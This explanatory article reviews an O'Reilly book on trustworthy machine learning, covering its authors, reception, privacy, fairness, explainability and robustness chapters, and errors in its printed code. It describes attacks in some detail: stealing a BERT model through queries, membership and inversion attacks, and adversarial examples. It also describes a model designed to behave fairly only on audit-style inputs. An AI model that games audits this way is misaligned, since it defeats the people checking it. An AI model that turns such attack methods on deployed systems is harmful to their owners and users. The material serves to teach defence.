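# Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning (O'Reilly, 2023) by Yada Pruksachatkun, Matthew McAteer and Subho Majumdar

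## What is the book, who wrote it, and how has it been received?

*Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning: Consistent, Transparent, and Fair AI Pipelines* is a technical guide by Yada Pruksachatkun, Matthew McAteer and Subho Majumdar. O'Reilly Media published it in January 2023 and lists it as 300 pages long and "intermediate to advanced" in level. A New Zealand bookshop lists 350 pages and Goodreads gives a February date, but the publisher's figures are safer to use. The book is for engineers and data scientists who already build machine-learning systems and now have to deploy them to real users. It is meant to turn methods from academic papers into working practice.

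Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make software that spots tumours in scans, an engineer collects thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The labelled scans are the training data, the adjusting is training, and the finished function is the model. A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and it can write by repeatedly choosing likely words. The "pipelines" in the book's subtitle are all the steps from collecting data through training to running the model for users. Problems can arise at any step. For example, a hospital might train on patient records that an attacker can later recover from the model, or users might send in photographs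 much darker than any in the training data.

What makes such a system trustworthy? In their preface Pruksachatkun and colleagues name four ways in which systems used in medicine, law and defence fall short: they may be insecure, fail unpredictably, perform notably worse for some groups than for others, or struggle to explain their decisions. Privacy, the subject of the first chapter, makes a fifth concern. Other lists run longer. *Developing machine learning systems worthy of trust for infection science*, a paper on medical uses, recounts the seven requirements that a European Commission expert group drew up:

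- people keep control of the system and can oversee it
- it works reliably and does no harm when something goes wrong
- it protects personal data and handles all data with care
- outsiders can see how it works
- it treats different groups of people fairly
- it is good for society and the environment
- someone answers for its results

The book covers most of these topics, though its table of contents has no heading on society or the environment and gives human oversight its own heading only in the last chapter. According to the infection-science paper, the European guidelines name the components of trustworthy AI but don't give specific direction on how to implement them. Pruksachatkun and colleagues wrote the book to fill that gap.

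Their case for a practical book is that research conditions differ from real ones. They write in the preface that academic datasets often lack the full variation of real-world data, and that a deployed model may later receive an entirely different kind of data. A method that does well in a paper may therefore do badly in a product, and engineers need to know how to check for this.

### The eight chapters and their code

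Alongside the printed text there is a public code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. McAteer's repository, *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning*, holds 19 notebooks, which are documents that mix explanation with code a reader can run piece by piece. Pruksachatkun and colleagues divide the book into eight chapters, and the notebooks fall among them as follows:

1. **Privacy.** Attacks that expose personal data or copy a model, and the defences against them. Three notebooks: an attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018; a demonstration of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals; and an example of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.
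2. **Fairness and Bias.** Cases from social media, hospital triage and the legal system, definitions of fairness, and ways to reduce harm before, during and after training. One notebook, which evaluates language models on BOLD, a collection of prompts for measuring bias in generated text.
3. **Model Explainability and Interpretability.** Methods for working out why a model gave the answer it did, and the pitfalls of those methods. Six notebooks, on subjects that include the early text generator GPT-2 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.
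4. **Robustness.** Whether a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs vary, by accident or through an attacker's design. Two notebooks, both on attacks.
5. **Secure and Trustworthy Data Generation.** Consent, personal information and sampling in real-world data, then artificial data as a supplement or substitute. Two notebooks, one using the 3D graphics program Blender and one using fractals.
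6. **More State-of-the-Art Research Questions.** How to recognise overhyped research claims, followed by short treatments of newer techniques, quantum machine learning among them. Two notebooks: one simulates federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and the other runs a neural network on encrypted data.
7. **From Theory to Practice.** Uncertainty, cause and effect, persuading colleagues to care, and "trust debt", the book's term for trust problems that a project leaves unresolved. Two notebooks: one on bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate how far a result might vary by resampling the data many times, and one on a "triangle plot".
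8. **An Ecosystem of Trust.** Standard documents that describe datasets and models, stages of human review, a public database of AI incidents, and rewards for people who report flaws. No notebook.

That accounts for eighteen. The nineteenth is a "Chapter 0" on loading saved models safely, which matches no chapter in the printed contents. Some common formats for saved models can hide code that runs when someone opens the file.

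Six notebooks cover explaining models, but only one covers fairness, although fairness is in the subtitle. The lack of code for Chapter 8 is easier to understand, because much of that chapter concerns documents and procedures. In it, Pruksachatkun and colleagues say that besides knowing the tools covered so far, a practitioner must also know how to combine them into something that a varied group of stakeholders can trust.

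Most chapters need a GPU, a graphics chip that speeds up training, and McAteer links each notebook to cloud services that provide one for free. The code has an Apache licence, so anyone can reuse it, including in commercial products. The examples use standard tools: PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, and the libraries of Hugging Face, a company that distributes ready-made models. The language models named in the chapter headings, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a few weeks before the book was published.

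### The authors

McAteer's repository credits all three as "co-first author". According to booksellers' biographies, all three work in companies and have research experience.

Pruksachatkun was a machine-learning scientist at Infinitus, a startup that automates telephone calls in the American healthcare system. Before that, she worked on trustworthy language processing at Amazon and led the first healthcare language project at ASAPP, another startup. As a graduate student at New York University, she studied transfer learning, which means training a model on one task so that it does better on another. She was the lead author of *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020), which examined when and why an extra round of such training helps. Two other papers on IIT Gandhinagar's list of her publications are more closely related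 to the book. One tests whether methods that protect a text classifier against swapped words also make it fairer, and Chapter 4 of the book has an extended example on word substitution. The other presents a dataset for identifying the tasks that hospital discharge notes leave for a physician to do. Her most recent traceable position is in an undated Eventible speaker profile, which describes her as "building" at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people starting companies.

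McAteer came to the subject from biology. He had worked in biomedical laboratories at MIT, Harvard Medical School and Brown University, then with Google's TensorFlow team on software for probabilistic models. When the book appeared, he was at Formic Labs, a startup that simulates cells on computers, and had also founded 5cube Labs, a consultancy that said it had served more than a hundred companies. The book's contents list reflects two of his earlier interests, private machine learning and technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes him as trying to make private machine learning easier to adopt. On the podcast Datacast, he discussed a side project in that area and his popular writing on technical debt, an idea the book adapts as "trust debt". His current job is uncertain.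 An undated entry for a "Matthew M." at The Org, a directory of company staff, mentions the O'Reilly book and a senior engineering role in generative AI at Meta, but not whether the role is current.

Majumdar's career is much better documented. A statistician with a doctorate from the University of Minnesota, he had led work on ethical AI at the telecoms company AT&T and co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a community for researchers in the field. In 2021 he and two co-authors also published a map of trustworthy machine-learning research, which was useful preparation for a book that condenses such research for engineers. The biography lists him at Splunk, whose software companies use to monitor their computer systems, but this was probably out of date when the book came out. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates the Splunk post to 2021–22 and lists him at Amazon's streaming service Twitch in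 2022–23. After working at the insurer GEICO in 2023, he co-founded Vijil, a startup that helps businesses build AI agents they can trust, and was its head of AI until 2025. He joined the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore as an assistant professor on 19 January 2026, according to the institute. Much of his research since the book has concerned the security and reliability of large language models. It includes garak, a tool for probing their weaknesses, and a study of how to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

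### Neighbouring books

Engineers looking for a book on this subject in early 2023 had other choices, including Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). Varshney starts from a similar complaint, that accuracy is not enough when a system's decisions have serious consequences. He asks that models be fair, free from tampering, reliable when conditions change and understandable to people. He goes further than the preface to *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning* by asking that the development process be transparent and inclusive, and that systems help people flourish in ways they consent to.

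The closer rival, also from O'Reilly, is *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* by Hall, Curtis and Pandey, a 466-page book published in April 2023. It treats the subject as risk management and draws on cybersecurity, data privacy and applied social science. A section of the preface explains how the book aligns with the voluntary framework for finding and managing AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the contents list, the first chapter opens with law, covering the EU's AI Act (then still a proposal), US federal and state rules, and product liability. The example datasets include credit records from Taiwan and chest X-rays. A bank's compliance team would find more about its obligations in this book. *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives far more room to language models and to cryptographic protection of data, which suits an engineer whose product handles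 text.

In October 2023, a team at the University of Tübingen turned its course into a free textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, for readers who want the theory. It critically reviews classic and recent papers, covers the intuitions and technical background behind them, and assumes basic knowledge of machine learning and deep learning. It therefore complements the O'Reilly guide more than it competes with it.

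### Reception

There is little public record of what readers thought of the book, and no signed review in a recognised outlet has come to light. Innovation Vista's *Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning · Book Review* looks like one, but it wrongly names Emily M. Bender, Tim Rocktäschel and Chris Wallace as the authors and gives the length as 600 pages. The page's writer, whether a person or a program, did not have the book to hand, so its praise is worthless as evidence.

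Practicing Trustworthy Machine Learning averages 4.95 out of 5 on Goodreads from 111 ratings, with 108 five-star ratings, one four-star and two three-star. The only written review is by McAteer, who says that he is an author. He calls it one of the best AI safety books with code, on the grounds that very few AI safety books have any, and warns that it assumes readers can already build a neural network in PyTorch. The other 110 ratings come without reasons, so we can't tell what those readers valued or how closely they read the book.

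Evidence of academic use is scarcer still. No dependable count of scholarly citations is available, and the book's record in the philosophy archive PhilArchive wrongly lists McAteer and Majumdar as its editors. Recent university courses on the same subject mostly do not use textbooks. At the University of Florida, Bindschaedler's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) neither requires nor recommends one and uses papers instead. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) also uses a reading list of research papers. A spring 2026 course, IST 597, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), has no required text, though its recommended readings include a general textbook on deep learning and a specialist one on adversarial robustness. These choices are little evidence about the O'Reilly guide in particular, which was written for working engineers. The closest match in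 subject matter is UCLA Extension's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), an online course that also names no textbook. Its students are asked to install SHAP and LIME, two tools for explaining a model's outputs that each have a notebook in McAteer's repository, and three of its eleven weeks cover generative AI and large language models.

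## How does the book approach privacy, fairness and explainability?

Chapters 1 and 2 use real cases to show why privacy and fairness matter before turning to methods and code. Chapter 3, on explainability, starts with terminology because researchers disagree about what it means to interpret or explain a model.

### Privacy

Early in Chapter 1, Pruksachatkun and colleagues list three cases of badly implemented privacy features: Apple's system for detecting child sexual abuse material, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, and the theft of models and data from "no-code" tools, which let people build models without programming. They then define terms including k-anonymity, which requires every record in a published table to match at least k − 1 others on identifying details such as age and postcode.

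The chapter then describes three kinds of attack:

- **Membership attacks** find out whether a particular record was in the training data, as Panchendrarajan and Bhoi (2021) explain. They are possible because a model often gives more confident answers about examples it was trained on. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was among them reveals a diagnosis.
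- **Model inversion** works backwards from a model's output to the data that produced it. In one version, which OpenMined's *Extracting Private Data from a Neural Network* describes, the attacker trains a second model to turn the first one's outputs back into inputs. Anyone who intercepts a stranger's results can then reconstruct what the stranger sent in.
- **Model extraction** copies the model itself. The attacker sends it many queries and trains a substitute on the answers.

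This list is still relevant. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks includes membership inference, model extraction and data reconstruction, which is closely related to inversion. It adds property inference, which means learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients who were women.

The chapter's main exercise is stealing a language model built on BERT. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed how cheap this can be. One of their targets was a version of BERT trained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They sent it 67,349 strings of random words, at an estimated cost of $62, and trained their own copy of BERT on the answers. The copy classified 90.1% of real sentences correctly, against 93.1% for the original. The method worked less well on harder tasks. At judging whether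 one sentence follows from another, the original scored 85.8% and the copy 76.3%. The attack was easier because anyone can download the basic BERT model, which already handles English well.

The section after the exercise covers defences against theft from "output logits", the raw scores behind a model's answer. Krishna and colleagues tested hiding the scores and returning only the final label. On the sentiment model, with scrambled Wikipedia text as queries, this lowered the copy's accuracy only from 91.4% to 91.3%. They also tried screening out suspicious queries, and watermarking, in which the service gives a few deliberately wrong answers so that its owner can later recognise a copy. Both stopped naive attackers but failed against those who adapted. A company that sells access to a model should therefore assume that a determined customer can make a rough copy.

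Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair of datasets and every S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or changing one person's record can barely alter the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

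An old survey technique called randomised response shows how this works. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0. A neighbour who thought there was a 10% chance that you had taken drugs can raise that to at most 25% on hearing your "yes". The researcher can still estimate the total. If 40% of people say "yes", the true share is about 30%, because 1/4 + 0.30/2 = 0.40. The coin flips make this estimate noisier, so the researcher has to survey more people.

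The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to limit how much any one example can influence each training step and then add random noise. This protects the training records, but a customer can still copy the model by querying it, as the chapter discusses in the section "Stealing a Differentially Privately Trained Model". The copy also protects those records, because the privacy guarantee covers anything that someone computes from the original model's answers.

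The chapter also covers three ways to keep data hidden during a computation:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a server work on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the key's holder can read.
- **Secure multi-party computation** typically splits each secret number into random-looking pieces, and each party computes on its own piece.
- **Federated learning** sends only updates to the model, not the data.

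None of them limits what the finished model gives away, so engineers may need to combine them with differential privacy.

Google has since trained an entire language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million training passages to see whether it would continue with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every non-private model in the Gemma family showed some. However, the guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose details appear in many documents gets weaker protection.

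The model is also much less capable. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that it is about as useful overall as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. When they had models write encyclopaedia articles on science topics, an automatic fact-checker judged 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Part of that gap could come from other differences between the two models. But accuracy also fell with privacy when they trained a single older model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI at different privacy levels. Its share of correct claims was 37.7%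 without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is no better than before the extra training. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, though human checkers also found more unsupported claims at that level.

Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The usual quality check, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it can fail to detect this problem. The private models often did better on perplexity while getting more facts wrong. A hospital that trains a private model to write patient summaries would have to test the summaries' accuracy separately.

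### Fairness

Adding noise during training to protect privacy can also make a model less fair. Noise that hides one person's record can hide patterns that appear only in a small group, so the model may lose more accuracy for minorities than for everyone else.

In the book's second chapter, *Fairness and Bias*, Pruksachatkun and colleagues use "bias" to mean societal bias. They distinguish this from a neural network's bias terms, which are numbers inside the model. Engineers can train large models without these terms, but doing so doesn't remove societal bias. The chapter's cases, beginning with images that users upload to Twitter, show how unfair models can harm people. They also show that fair models are hard to build because the data comes from unfair human systems.

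The chapter distinguishes two ideas of fairness. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, which is close to the book's later view of fairness as a kind of robustness. Its weakness is that someone must decide which people count as similar. Parity fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, the parity gap in approvals is 30 percentage points.

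Is that lender unfair? Suppose it approved everyone who would repay and no one else, so it made no mistakes in either group. To close the gap by approving 45 people from each group, it would have to turn away 15 people in group A who would repay and lend to 15 in group B who would not.

The conflict doesn't depend on the lender being perfect. Here is a model with equal error rates for both groups, approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not:

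| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Good applicants approved | 48 | 24 |
| Bad applicants approved | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

The error rates match, but the approval rates don't, and approved applicants in group A are much more likely to repay than those in group B. As long as the groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model like this one cannot equalise all three measures. Someone has to choose which measure matters, and the choice depends partly on why the repayment rates differ. If group B repays less often because earlier lenders charged it more, the case for equal approval rates is stronger.

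#### Measuring bias in generated text

A language model that generates text doesn't approve or reject people, so engineers need another way to measure its fairness. The chapter's notebook uses *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), which Pruksachatkun helped to create. Its 23,679 prompts are the openings of sentences from English Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Language models complete the prompts, and software scores each completion for sentiment, toxicity, emotion and "regard", meaning how favourably it portrays the group. For professions, the software also checks whether the text leans male or female. Wikipedia's own sentences serve as the baseline.

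The models mostly showed more bias than Wikipedia. For prompts about science and technology jobs, GPT-2 generated 146 completions that leaned male and 19 that leaned female, compared with 66 and 10 in the original Wikipedia sentences. Across all text sources, 8.2% of passages about African Americans had negative sentiment, compared with 7.5% for European Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

The result of a bias test can depend on the measure. Passages about men were more often negative in sentiment than passages about women (6.9% against 4.7%), which suggests a bias against men. But GPT-2's output was more often negative in regard for women than for men (33% against 28%). A team that ran only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion. Some groups also have too few prompts to support firm conclusions, such as Hinduism, which has only 12.

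Majumdar (2022) also used BOLD in *AVID-2022-R0005*, a November 2022 report for a public database of AI flaws. The report records that the small language model GPT-Neo-125M wrote more toxic completions for prompts about Islam than for prompts about other religions.

Only part of BOLD is still in use. Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, has a version that keeps the sentiment and regard measures but replaces the toxicity scorer, because the original was never released. It leaves out the emotion and gender measures for similar reasons. In July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had an average toxicity score of 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reassuring about toxicity, but the published scores are averages for whole domains, such as race, so they don't show whether the model treats one group worse than another. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that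 BOLD covers only English and may inherit Wikipedia's biases.

#### Reducing bias

Pruksachatkun and colleagues sort the remedies by when an engineer applies them. *How Weights Biases and MS Fairlearn can help deal with Model and Dataset Bias*, a guide hosted by the software company Weights & Biases, gives examples that show the difference:

- **Before training (pre-processing),** engineers change the data. A "disparate impact remover" edits the values of features such as income so that the groups look more alike, while keeping the order of people within each group.
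- **During training (in-processing),** they change the goal. In adversarial de-biasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first learns to be accurate while making that guess harder.
- **After training (post-processing),** they change the outputs. One method works out how often to flip decisions in each group so that the error rates match.

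Post-processing suits teams that use someone else's model and cannot retrain it, but it may require knowing each person's group, which a company may not be allowed to record or use. For text generation, an engineer can instead steer the model as it generates text. *ROBBIE* (2023) compared three remedies and found that one, self-debiasing, generally reduced the biases that BOLD exposes, though it worked better on GPT-2 than on the chatbot BB3. Engineers therefore have to test a remedy on their own model. They also have to test models for bias before choosing one, because *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini et al., 2021) found no general rule about whether large, regular or compressed language models are more biased when they classify toxic text.

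More recent work shows that older tests can miss a lot. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note that the best models now score almost perfectly on BBQ, a popular test that asks models questions about stereotypes. So they had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages instead. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model filled in. They looked for associations in which a trait appeared at least twice as often as usual, and asked 247 people in Britain which ones were harmful.

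Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 tended to put Jewish characters in finance. Each story may be inoffensive on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares rates across many stories. Parity fairness relies on the same reasoning. About half of a typical model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so an English-only test like BOLD would miss many of them. More capable models did no better. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes helped somewhat, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

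### Explainability

In the third chapter, *Model Explainability and Interpretability*, Pruksachatkun and colleagues observe that people often use the two words interchangeably. They give two definitions of interpretability: how well people can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently people can predict a model's output. They contrast these definitions, which both concern a model's decisions, with explainability. In common usage, people can follow an interpretable model directly, such as a short list of rules, whereas an explanation is an account that someone produces afterwards for a model too complicated to follow.

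The chapter covers models that are interpretable by design, as well as the explanation tools LIME and SHAP. Both tools can work without access to the model's internals, by changing the input and observing how the output changes. For text, this usually means deleting or masking words.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model gives the phrase "not bad" a 0.70 probability of being positive. With both words removed it gives 0.50, with "not" alone 0.40, and with "bad" alone 0.10. To find a word's credit, add the words one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each word makes:

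- **"not"** changes the score by −0.10 if it comes first (0.50 to 0.40) and by +0.60 if it comes after "bad" (0.10 to 0.70). The average is +0.25.
- **"bad"** changes the score by −0.40 if it comes first (0.50 to 0.10) and by +0.30 if it comes after "not" (0.40 to 0.70). The average is −0.05.

The credits add up to +0.20, the difference between 0.70 and 0.50. The method's main appeal is that it accounts for the whole prediction in this way. But the effect of "bad" is large and depends on the word before it, while its credit of −0.05 makes it seem hardly to matter. The full calculation also grows quickly with the number of words. Two words have four possible combinations and twenty have more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

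LIME fits a simple formula to the same kind of data, adding a fixed amount for each word present and giving more weight to versions close to the original text. Suppose the full phrase has a weight of 1, a version with one word missing has 0.5, and the empty version has 0.1. The best-fitting formula then gives "not" +0.46 and "bad" +0.16. So "bad" raises the score according to LIME and lowers it according to SHAP, even though both use the same four outputs of the same model. Both calculations are correct. They differ because LIME gives the most weight to what happens near the full phrase, where deleting "bad" lowers the score, while SHAP averages over every order in which the words can be added. An engineer who shows such numbers to a customer needs to know what each method measures.

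For images, the chapter covers saliency maps, with two notebooks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A basic saliency map highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect the model's score. With CLIP, an engineer can see which parts of a photograph most affect how well it matches "a dog", then do the same for "a sofa". The map doesn't show what the model has recognised in those parts.

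The chapter's heading "Risks of Deceptive Interpretability" points to one danger in these methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs that no real user would send, so a dishonest lender could build a model that spots such inputs and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The explanations would not reveal the discrimination. Another section urges readers to approach the limits of interpretability with a "security mindset", which applies here because an auditor has to consider that someone may have designed the model to pass the audit.

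The other heading is "A Possible Trade-off Between Explainability and Privacy". Explanations can make the extraction attacks of Chapter 1 easier. For example, if a lender's score is three times income minus twice debt, a saliency explanation for any applicant consists of the numbers 3 and −2, which is the entire model.

Researchers are still working on this conflict. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025) proposes using knowledge of cause and effect to manage trade-offs among explainability, fairness, privacy and accuracy. LIME or SHAP might show that an applicant's postcode lowered a credit score. A causal model could also represent whether living there makes people less likely to repay or is merely correlated with low income, which matters when deciding whether the lender should use postcodes. But someone has to supply that causal knowledge,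 which is much easier for a loan form with ten fields than for a language model that can receive any text.

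## How does the book test robustness, and do its examples work?

Chapter 4, which anyone can read in full online as O'Reilly's *Robustness*, is about testing whether a model still gives correct answers when its inputs vary. Most of its general advice is sound, and its two attacks on an image classifier are good demonstrations. Its main example using text is much weaker, because the code doesn't run as printed and one of its two quality checks works backwards.

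Pruksachatkun and colleagues divide robustness tests into non-adversarial and adversarial ones, as does a later primer, *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024). In non-adversarial tests, engineers decide in advance which changes to apply to the input, choosing ones that real users might produce. In adversarial tests, they search for changes that make the model fail. The search can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts, or targeted, where they want a particular one, such as a self-driving car classifying a dog as a cat. Pruksachatkun and colleagues recommend both kinds of test because inputs designed to fool a model are unlikely to resemble most of the inputs it receives day to day.

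For photographs, the preset changes include cropping, slanting, rotating and covering part of the picture. For text, the chapter varies a question to a voice assistant, "What is the full name of Thailand's capital city?" One version begins with "Uh", another replaces "name" with "mane", as if misheard, and a third is in Scots. The suggested paraphrase, "What is Bangkok's full name?", is a poor test because it names the city, so the assistant no longer needs to know what Thailand's capital is.

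Whether a change is fair also depends on the model's task. If someone asks for cheap Indian restaurants, an engineer can change "Indian" to "Thai" to test a model that only has to recognise a restaurant search. The same change would be unfair to a model that has to identify the cuisine, because the correct answer would change.

### Fairness as a kind of robustness

The Scots example is also about fairness. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest thinking of fairness as robustness to changes that stem from demographic factors. A model that learned mostly from one group's speech will probably do worse for people who speak differently.

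Pruksachatkun, the book's first author, had already tested this idea with Krishna and other colleagues in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021). They trained text classifiers to give the same answer when words are replaced with synonyms, then measured unfairness by adding up how far each group's rates of correct and false alarms were from the overall rates. For a classifier of toxic comments, this total fell from 0.508 to 0.184, a large gain in fairness. But the classifier got somewhat worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, and its score fell from 0.957 to 0.913 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

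The gain was much smaller for a model that identified people's occupations from their biographies, where the gap fell only from 0.131 to 0.127. Allowing swaps such as "he" for "she" reduced it further, to 0.104. But allowing these swaps made the toxicity classifier less fair than synonym training alone did (0.237 against 0.184), perhaps because the list of swaps had no words for sexual orientation or non-binary gender.

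Robustness can help with fairness but doesn't guarantee it. A lender's model could ignore every word that reveals an applicant's group and still fail a parity test for fairness, because the groups may differ in income.

### The word-substitution example

The chapter's longest text example is a program that makes test sentences by replacing nouns with synonyms. It looks up each of a sentence's nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and writes a new sentence for each synonym. It should then keep only the sentences that are still fluent and have the same meaning as the original.

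The measure of fluency is perplexity, which the program computes with GPT-2. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Gibberish gets a high perplexity because the model gives its tokens low probabilities. The chapter's rule is to keep a new sentence if its perplexity is no more than 30 points above the original's.

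A fluent sentence can still mean something different, so there is also a check on meaning. An encoder, which is another neural network, turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors A and B is:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The program keeps sentences that score above 0.95.

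### Errors in the printed code

The fluency check subtracts in the wrong order. It subtracts the new sentence's perplexity from the original's and accepts any result below 30. If the perplexity rises from 40 to 400, the result is −360, so the program keeps the less fluent sentence. It rejects only sentences that are more fluent than the original, with perplexity at least 30 points lower.

The meaning check doesn't run. The program passes two raw sentences to a function that expects vectors, and Python stops with an error because it can't multiply text. An earlier function in the chapter is supposed to convert sentences to vectors, but it stores a result as `embs_2` and then refers to `emb_2`, which doesn't exist. Correcting the name isn't enough, because the function also gives the vectors a shape that the multiplication step can't handle.

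The cut-off of 0.95 is doubtful too. The book's example of a valid paraphrase, two sentences about the popularity of the keto diet, scores 0.7476, so the book's own program would reject it. A strict cut-off makes some sense for single-word swaps, which usually change a sentence less than a full rewrite does, but one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving its vector almost the same. The only other scored pair is a non-paraphrase at 0.5709, and two pairs are too few to set a cut-off.

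It also seems that nobody checked the published results closely. The chapter lists six altered versions of "Hate is the opposite of love", but one is identical to the original and another is "Hate is the opposite of beloved". The identical one probably appears because the code keeps only the second word of a two-word synonym, which turns "sexual love" back into "love". The printed program can't run, so a different version must have produced the list.

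Pruksachatkun and colleagues refer readers to the notebooks for the full code of the similarity function, but neither of the Chapter 4 notebooks in McAteer's repository covers this example. The repository's front page gives no corrections to the printed text. Readers can look for corrections, or submit them, through the errata link on the publisher's page.

These mistakes are easy to fix. An engineer needs to reverse the subtraction, convert the sentences to vectors correctly, and choose a cut-off by scoring pairs of sentences that people have already judged. But a team that fixes only the errors that stop the program will leave the fluency check backwards, because it produces no error message. The team could then test its model on nonsense and conclude that the model isn't robust.

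### A faster method in the wrong category

Trying every combination of synonyms soon becomes impractical. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰ − 1 variants, or about 60 million. Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore recommend A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which replaces the most important words first. Yoo and Qi introduced it in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021).

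Older methods measured a word's importance by deleting it and seeing how much the model's confidence changed, which meant running the model once per word. A2T uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every word. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while an older method called TextFooler took 17,268. Some of the time saved came from using a smaller model to compare meanings.

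The chapter presents the deletion method as Yoo and Qi's definition of importance, but they describe it in order to replace it. The chapter also puts A2T under non-adversarial tests, while Yoo and Qi call it an attack because it searches for sentences that fool the model. A model that fails on half of A2T's sentences may therefore fail on far fewer of its users' sentences, even though Pruksachatkun and colleagues say that such methods create examples a model will most likely meet in production.

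### Two attacks on an image classifier

The image examples are better. One uses HopSkipJump, an attack from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). It starts with an image that the model labels differently from the target photograph, then makes it more like the photograph while keeping the label different. The result can look like the photograph but get the wrong label.

To choose a direction, the attack tries small random steps from the boundary where the model's answer changes. It reverses the steps that make the label correct, then averages them with the steps that keep it wrong. If steps up and left keep the label wrong, while steps down and right make it correct, the average points up and to the left, and the attack moves in that direction next.

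The attack therefore estimates the direction of the gradient from the model's answers alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues describe adversarial methods as gradient-based, and as using a second model that learns to trick the first. HopSkipJump fits the first description only loosely, because it never needs the model's own gradients, and it doesn't fit the second, because it trains no second model. Chen and colleagues need only the model's final label, so a company can't assume its model is safe just because outsiders can't see inside it.

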